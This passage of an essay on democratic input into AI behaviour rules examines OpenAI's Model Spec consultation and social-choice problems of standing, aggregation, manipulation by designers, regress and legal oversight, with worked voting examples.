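### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a February update that drew on outside feedback. OpenAI also said it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people because it wanted to consider much broader public input in the future.

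In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported on a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four replies to each of between five and 20 prompts and explained their rankings, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI selected prompts on topics where people might disagree. It generated three of the replies to reflect different opinions and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o.

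To compare participants' answers with the Model Spec, OpenAI had another model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same replies according to the document. Its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement figure is hard to interpret. If it refers to pairs, it is well above the 50% expected from random rankings, but it still leaves a disagreement on one pair in five. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the document itself.

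OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model proposed changes, and OpenAI kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed, and the automated method missed, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read every answer in a consultation of millions of people.

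The consultation had no voting rule for settling conflicts between participants. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, and its internal reviewers decided what to do about them. The reviewers considered the company's safety policy, its existing plans, and risks that people might not notice when judging one conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. These considerations are reasonable, but they gave the reviewers many grounds for rejecting a proposal.

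OpenAI accepted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest because of its principles or practical difficulties. The consultation was therefore advisory. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly describes collective alignment as a mechanism for public feedback. The company published changes it accepted and areas where it did not follow the participants, so outsiders can see some of the cases where it used its own judgment.

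OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It said that a process with many automated steps may not be legitimate enough because the steps can be hard to interpret. Clearer steps would help, but OpenAI would still have had the final say, even though its announcement began by saying that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

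The accepted changes, which were due to appear in the next version of the Model Spec, show that the consultation influenced OpenAI's written rules. To show that it also influenced the models, OpenAI would need to compare their behaviour before and after training on the new rules.

### Approval from people who lose

The food project has the most direct evidence of approval, but everyone the researchers interviewed had helped build the algorithm. To find out whether the consultation made a difference, they could have shown the same algorithm to similar people and told only some of them how the charity had developed it.

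It would be even more useful to ask those who would lose from the change. One organisation received 59 donations over the five months, while the algorithm would have given no organisation more than 20. Suppose the director of that organisation had taken no part in the project, but learned how the vote worked and thought it was a good reason to accept fewer donations. This would support the claim that the procedure gives people a reason to accept a result they dislike much more strongly than the approval of people who enjoyed taking part.

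Even the director's approval wouldn't show that the charity had the right to decide. The charity has a good claim to that right because donors give it food to distribute and organisations choose to receive it. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted far more people than the charity did, but their right to set rules for so many users is disputed, and neither company let participants overrule it.

| | Moral Machine | Kidney exchange | WeBuildAI | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's Model Spec |
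|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counted | Visitors to the website | Survey participants, but not patients or doctors as such | Staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors | US adults familiar with generative AI | People in 19 countries who could read English |
| Who answered | 1.3 million visitors | 100 people, then another 289 | 23 participants | 1,002 people | About 1,000 people |
| How they answered | Choices between two outcomes | Lists of attributes, then choices between patients | Choices between recipients, and scoring rules | Votes on statements, including their own | Rankings of four replies, with reasons |
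| Rule | Average of everyone's weights | Bradley–Terry weights, used only to break ties | Borda count with group weights | Group-aware consensus with a cut-off | No formal rule; focus on shared preferences |
| Final say | Researchers | Researchers | The charity's dispatcher | Researchers | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| What changed | A prototype | Simulated matches | Simulated donations | An experimental model's behaviour | Planned changes to the written rules |
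| Evidence of approval | None from the voting test | None from the simulations | Favourable interviews with participants | Votes for the principles, not for the model | No check of the final proposals with participants |

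## Who decides on the procedure

In all five consultations, someone had decided much of the procedure before the first participant answered. For example, the 1,002 Americans who voted on principles for a chatbot did not vote on how to score the statements or on whether people unfamiliar with generative AI should take part. The researchers could have asked the public about these choices too, but they would first have had to decide whom to ask.

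### Why designers cannot abstain

Seth Baum argues that designers can't avoid this position. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A consultation can't start until someone has decided on standing, elicitation and aggregation.
2. Different decisions can lead to different results.
3. None of the decisions is neutral, because society has no single aggregate view that could show which one is correct.
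4. So whoever sets up a consultation makes an ethical choice and can't hand that choice over to the consultation.

The first premise is hard to deny, because even if people can use a procedure to change its own rules, their first vote has to follow rules that already exist.

The second premise has exceptions. Seth Baum accepts that if everyone agrees, the method of combining their views makes no difference. Some theorists expect superintelligent beings to arrive at the same values, which would remove the problem, but Baum says nobody can count on that in advance. When people disagree, the premise is often true, as with the 23 voters whose rankings produced a different winner under each of three rules.

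People are most likely to resist the third premise, because giving everyone an equal vote looks neutral even though it can leave a minority's interests to the majority. Seth Baum mentions the US Senate, in which each state has two seats whatever its population, under a compromise made in 1787 to protect small states. Voters in large states can complain that their votes count for less, but small states would have a complaint if seats depended on population.

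He also discusses *protected values*, which people refuse to trade off against anything else. Suppose one person thinks nobody may ever pollute the air excessively, and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. A procedure that measures how strongly people hold their views could give these opposing views infinite strength. The designer can set a maximum strength, but this misrepresents both people, who each believe no trade is acceptable.

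Some choices are better than others even though none is neutral. Ignoring the people who live beside a road is harder to defend than giving them somewhat too much weight. The lack of a neutral choice means only that designers need reasons for their choices, and that "we just asked people" isn't a sufficient reason.

### How much the argument proves

Seth Baum concludes that attention should move away from social choice and towards these underlying decisions. He supports this by comparing an AI system that follows society's combined values with one that tries to maximise welfare. Both may make a self-driving car save energy if they count future generations, or drive fast if they don't. The decision about who counts can therefore matter more than the choice between the two approaches.

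This point about the car's speed is a good one, but it leaves out how the designers chose that speed. Even if the two cars drive identically, the people affected had a say in only one of the decisions. The two approaches can also give different results when everyone agrees on who counts. If living adults disagree about how a chatbot should discuss assisted dying, a developer who consults them may reach a different answer from one who applies a theory of welfare.

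Seth Baum also says that social choice can "at most" reduce how much designers impose their own views. I think this concession matters more than his strong conclusion, because the reduction could be large. Suppose a developer faces 1,000 contested questions. If it decides alone, its own views settle all of them. If it chooses an electorate, a way of asking and a voting rule beforehand, those choices affect all 1,000 answers, but it probably can't predict most of the answers. A developer that keeps trying different rules until it likes the results has given up very little control.

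### Moving moral judgment elsewhere

Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views still requires moral judgment, but moves that judgment elsewhere, often to where it is harder to see.

Their main example is a program that must decide whether to remove a social media post containing "Napalm Girl", a photograph that shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. They distinguish three kinds of aggregation that such a decision might need.

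*Value aggregation* combines the moral considerations that apply to each option. Removing the photograph follows norms about protecting children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up violates those norms but avoids suppressing the document and keeps public-domain material available. If the program counts the points in favour of each option, leaving the photograph up wins two to one. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

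*Uncertainty aggregation* combines judgments that depend on different facts or moral theories, giving each a weight equal to its probability. Suppose removing the photograph scores 0 on every theory. A theory that puts history first has a probability of 60% and gives 2 points to leaving it up, while one that puts the child's dignity first has a probability of 40% and gives −4. The expected score for leaving it up is

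$$0.6\times 2+0.4\times(-4)=-0.4$$

so the program removes the photograph, although the more probable theory favours keeping it.

*Social aggregation* combines the judgments of different people, for example through a vote among the site's users. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik call this "choice aggregation" in their mathematical model.

When a designer uses a vote to avoid weighing dignity against history, each voter still has to weigh them, and the designer has to decide whose judgments count and how to combine them. If a reward model is then trained on the votes, it becomes hard to tell how anyone weighed the two.

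This is a good objection to treating a vote as a substitute for ethics, but a weaker one to voting itself, because legitimacy depends partly on who makes a moral judgment. A vote can be an improvement if it moves that judgment from a few employees to the people who will live with the result. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation either. They want its assumptions to be explicit and open to challenge and revision.

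Another question is which decisions a group should make at all. Someone who considers nudity wrong may want her own phone to block nude pictures, and a rule chosen by all users could take that decision away from her. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that a voting rule can't always leave such matters to individuals while also meeting other reasonable conditions. A developer therefore has to separate personal settings from shared rules before anyone votes, and people will disagree about some cases.

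### An open choice and an accidental one

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik present their argument as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, who could give a good reply. A developer who declines to choose an aggregation rule will still use one, because fitting a reward model combines people's preferences in what Conitzer and colleagues call a "rather intransparent or flawed" way. Since a rule will be used either way, it is better to choose it openly and for good reasons.

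This reply holds even if the choice isn't neutral. The two papers are closer on this point than they seem, because Conitzer and colleagues say that developers must carefully consider who the stakeholders are and how to weigh their input, and they recommend measures for transparency and accountability.

If a developer chooses its procedure openly, a user who dislikes the Borda count can argue against it. It also helps if the developer chooses before seeing people's answers, because it then can't pick the rule that produces its favourite result. But openness alone doesn't let people change the procedure, since the developer can publish good reasons for it and still ignore every objection.

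### How designers can bias the result

A developer who understands these procedures can also abuse them. In his paper on manipulation, Seth Baum describes how designers could bias each of the three choices.

Whoever chooses the procedure could give standing only to people likely to agree with them. A self-driving car operator that wants its cars to drive fast, for example, might hold its consultation in an app that only passengers use. Whoever writes the questions could also bias the answers by using loaded wording or leaving out options. "Should cars waste passengers' time?" will probably get different answers from "Should cars slow down to protect children?"

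To bias aggregation, designers could copy politicians who *gerrymander*, or draw electoral districts to favour their own party. In the earlier example, 58 of the 100 passengers and residents wanted a slow default and 42 wanted a fast one. Suppose the operator divides them into five groups of 20 and gives each group one vote:

| Group | Fast | Slow | The group's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | Fast |
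| 2 | 11 | 9 | Fast |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | Fast |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | Slow |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | Slow |
| Total | 42 | 58 | Fast, by 3 to 2 |

Designers can also leave the procedure alone and try to change what people value before asking them. The operator might spend a year advertising the pleasures of fast travel. Seth Baum accepts some influence of this kind. He defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics and arguing in public, which can help people form better views. He objects to methods such as disinformation and forced assimilation, which favour people with money or power over people with good arguments.

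Past violence can bias a procedure even if its designers mean well. Seth Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to give more moral weight to nonhumans and future generations, and that they would be a larger share of the world's population if so many had not died in genocides. A system that gives everyone alive an equal vote therefore underrepresents those values. Correcting this seems hard, because nobody knows how many people would otherwise be alive or what they would think. Still, the example shows that designers need to justify even a rule as natural as counting everyone alive.

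Seth Baum suggests three standards for telling good influence from bad: whether society's existing collective decisions, such as its laws, allow the influence, whether it improves the procedure, and whether it is good according to an independent ethical theory. The first two can fail in extreme cases. If someone kills their opponents before a vote, a procedure that counts only living people can still be followed correctly. In a dictatorship, there may be no collectively chosen law against the killing either, so we need an independent ethical theory to conclude that it is wrong.

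One of his proposals is to let social choice decide only within limits set by another theory. An AI system could mainly try to maximise wellbeing and follow people's collective values wherever doing so reduces wellbeing only slightly. This would limit the damage from a rigged vote, but it would give more power to whoever defines wellbeing and decides what counts as a slight reduction.

Seth Baum compares a biased consultation to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to appear legitimate. The comparison is too harsh for a developer who makes honest mistakes, but outsiders who see only the result may have trouble telling such mistakes from deliberate bias.

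### A vote on who votes

Letting people vote on the procedure may not fully take power over it away from designers, because someone must still decide who can vote. An earlier vote on that question would need voters too, and so on. Philosophers call a series like this a *regress*.

In the fleet example, a vote among the 40 passengers gives a fast default, and a vote among all 100 passengers and residents gives a slow one. Suppose people support whichever electorate will give them the speed they want. If the passengers vote on who should vote, they will choose themselves by 30 to 10. If all 100 people vote on it, they will choose to include everyone by 58 to 42. Each group would choose itself as the electorate, so the result depends on which group votes first.

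People don't always vote so selfishly, since men did give women the vote, but women had to wait for men to agree. Seth Baum reports that Mahendra Prasad calls the general difficulty the "democratic imposition problem", because someone has to impose some values to set up a procedure that is meant to be legitimate.

Voting on the aggregation rule leads to a similar problem. Franz Dietrich's *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* (2005) gives several reasons to doubt that it would help. Even if everyone accepts the method for choosing a rule, the rule may win only narrowly. People who disagree about the rule are also unlikely to agree on how to choose one, because that is often a harder question. With three voters and three replies, for example, the voters' rankings can combine in 216 ways. A rule has to pick a winner for each combination, so there are 3<sup>216</sup>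 possible rules, or about 10<sup>103</sup>. And if people disagree about how to choose a rule, they can also disagree about how to settle that dispute.

The regress means that the first step needs some justification other than another vote. Some consultations can still be worthwhile without an endless series of earlier votes, each approving the electorate for the next. No democratic state began with such a series either.

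### Choosing what most people's procedures support

Dietrich proposes a way to reach a decision without first agreeing on a procedure. His premise, which he calls *Procedural Autonomy*, is that a group's own views about procedures should determine how it combines its members' answers, even if the group wants a monarchy.

Each person names the procedure they think is right, whether or not it helps them. We then apply each named procedure to the answers people actually gave, and choose the option that the most people's procedures support. If *x* is the profile and *f*<sub>i</sub> is the procedure person *i* thinks right, the group chooses

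$$y^*\in\arg\max_y\;\left|\{i:f_i(x)=y\}\right|$$

We can try this on the 23 voters who disagreed about whether a chatbot should decline to discuss assisted dying (A), set out both sides (B) or give its opinion (C). Suppose they have these views about procedures:

| Procedure | People who think it right | Its winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 8 | C |
| Instant runoff | 6 | A |
| Ranked pairs | 5 | B |
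| Plurality | 4 | B |

Under Dietrich's rule, B wins because nine people favour procedures that select it, against eight for C and six for A. The people who favour ranked pairs and those who favour plurality don't have to settle their disagreement, because both procedures select B. If the group had instead held a plurality vote on procedures, the Borda count would have won and the chatbot would have given its opinion.

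Dietrich shows that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of conditions he derives from Procedural Autonomy. He also has to assume that the rule shouldn't depend on how close the options are to each other. That assumption is reasonable for candidates in an election but less so for a default speed. If five people's procedures give 58, 59, 60, 90 and 90 miles per hour, the rule picks 90, although three of the five gave almost the same lower speed.

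The rule is also easy to manipulate, as Dietrich acknowledges. Suppose each of the 23 voters names whichever procedure makes their own first choice win. A then gets eight votes, B nine and C six, so the method becomes a plurality vote on the replies. A developer could reduce manipulation by asking about procedures before anyone knows how the others have ranked the replies. But many users would have no opinion about ranked pairs. Dietrich allows for a version in which only a committee gives its views on procedures, but then someone has to choose the committee.

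His method therefore solves only part of the problem. It takes the group and the list of permitted procedures as given, so the operator would still have to decide whether the residents belong to the group. It also requires people to accept Procedural Autonomy, which Dietrich presents as an assumption. Someone who thinks most people are poor judges of procedures could reasonably reject it. The method also uses only each person's favourite procedure. If we wanted to consider which procedures people think are worst as well, we would have to choose among several plausible ways to do it, and the original disagreement would return.

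### Choosing rules by their properties

People who have never heard of the Borda count may still have views about what makes a decision acceptable. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, develop a way to describe such views mathematically. They divide a decision into the profile, the rule and the outcome. An *axiom* is a requirement that a decision either meets or violates, and it can concern any of these parts. One person might demand that the group use a particular rule, while another cares only that the majority's favourite wins.

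This difference leads to an objection to Dietrich's method. In the last example, the four people who think plurality is right get the outcome plurality would have produced. But the group didn't use plurality, and with a different profile the result might have differed from plurality's. The four will be satisfied if they care only about the outcome, but not if they think the group should have followed their rule. Abramowitz and Mattei point out that Dietrich's method works as intended only if people care just about the outcome.

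They also show that sometimes no single rule satisfies the most people in every situation. Their example can be applied to a chatbot that can be either cautious or frank. Ana accepts any decision that matches what the majority of users want. Ben accepts only a rule that the chatbot always be cautious, and Carla accepts only a rule that it always be frank.

| Rule | If the majority wants caution | If the majority wants frankness |
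|---|---|---|
| Always be cautious | Ana and Ben accept | Ben accepts |
| Always be frank | Carla accepts | Ana and Carla accept |
| Follow the majority | Ana accepts | Ana accepts |

If a developer tries to satisfy two people every time by choosing whichever fixed rule matches what the majority wants, it is following the majority, a procedure only Ana accepts. Telling Ben that it had used the cautious rule would mislead him, because it would have been frank if the majority had wanted that.

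Abramowitz and Mattei call a more general version of this the *Decision-Evaluation Paradox*. A requirement can pick out one outcome in every situation, yet a rule that always produces those outcomes can still violate the requirement. For example, a requirement could allow the chatbot to be cautious only under a fixed rule of caution and frank only under a fixed rule of frankness, with the majority deciding which. A rule of following the majority produces the right outcomes but violates the requirement, because it is neither of those fixed rules.

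The framework makes it easier to see what people disagree about, and it gives developers a reason to describe accurately the rule they use. But it doesn't end the regress, because someone still has to decide whose axioms count, turn ordinary statements into precise axioms, and settle conflicts between those axioms. Satisfying as many people as possible is itself a rule that some could reject.

### Results that hold under many procedures

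Sometimes the choice of procedure makes no difference. Suppose 36 of the 40 passengers and 48 of the 60 residents want cars to slow down near schools. The proposal wins by 36 to 4 if only passengers vote and by 84 to 16 if everyone votes equally. If each resident's vote has weight *w*, the proposal gets 36 + 48*w* votes against 4 + 12*w*, so it wins whatever *w* is. The operator can adopt it without settling how much the residents should count.

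Checking whether several procedures give the same result is a useful test. If they do, a person who prefers one of the other procedures has no grounds to complain that the operator's choice of procedure changed the result. But someone has to list the procedures to compare. If the list includes, for each person, a procedure in which that person alone decides, only unanimous decisions will pass. If it contains only votes by passengers and residents, it may leave out future people who would be affected. A designer could also list several procedures that all favour the same result.

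The test helps least when people disagree most. The default speed fails it because some reasonable criteria of standing favour a fast default and others favour a slow one. The operator can still disclose this instead of presenting one result as what the public wants.

### Appeal and revision

A poor first procedure does less harm if people can correct it later. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik want people to be able to challenge an AI system's decisions and the system to respond to new perspectives. For example, a participant in Anthropic's consultation could have appealed against the removal of the statement that an AI should report illegal activity.

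The right to appeal must extend beyond the original electorate. If only passengers can ask the fleet's operator for a new vote, they can keep confirming their own control. Residents need to be able to object to their exclusion, and someone other than the operator should hear the objection so that the operator isn't judging its own decision.

Revision also has limits. Changing the weights used to allocate kidneys can't help a patient who died under the old ones. A chatbot may also influence its users' values, so its developer would need a record of their views from before the launch to compare with later ones. But people also change their minds for good reasons.

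### An outside body with its own authority

Courts, regulators and legislatures can set limits on a consultation, and their authority comes from neither the consultation nor the developer. Fiduciary law, for example, requires a *fiduciary*, such as a lawyer or trustee, to act with loyalty and care towards the people they serve. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, propose a procedure for building AI systems whose operators have such duties. The designer first has to identify the legal context and the people the system must serve. Benthall and Shekman point out that designers have to answer these non-technical questions before the technical work begins.

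The law can also restrict the reasons for a choice. Trustees and company directors have a *duty of impartiality* when the people they serve have conflicting interests. They don't have to treat everyone equally, but self-interest and favouritism must not influence how they balance those interests. If the fleet's operator had this duty towards both passengers and residents, it could choose among several defensible weights, but it couldn't base its choice on the extra money that fast cars earn. The duty addresses Seth Baum's worry about designers who choose a defensible option for a bad reason. Courts can review a fiduciary's conduct afterwards, although proving a motive may be difficult.

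Fiduciary duties solve only part of the problem. They protect the people the fiduciary legally serves, who could be the passengers but not the residents. They also concern people's best interests, so a fiduciary could fulfill these duties without giving anyone a vote. Benthall and Shekman called the application of these duties to computer systems an unsettled area of law.

A legislature could go further by deciding who must have a say and which choices the developer may make. But Seth Baum expects that an AI system built in a country with a heavily biased democracy might inherit that democracy's biases, especially if the state helps to design it. He doesn't think private development is safer, since a system designed to maximise shareholder value is also likely to be biased.

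The regress applies to legislatures as well, since someone had to decide who could vote in the first election. But legislatures have an advantage over companies, because citizens can already vote legislators out and, in many countries, challenge their decisions in court. This advantage is smaller when the decisions concern a chatbot with users in many countries.
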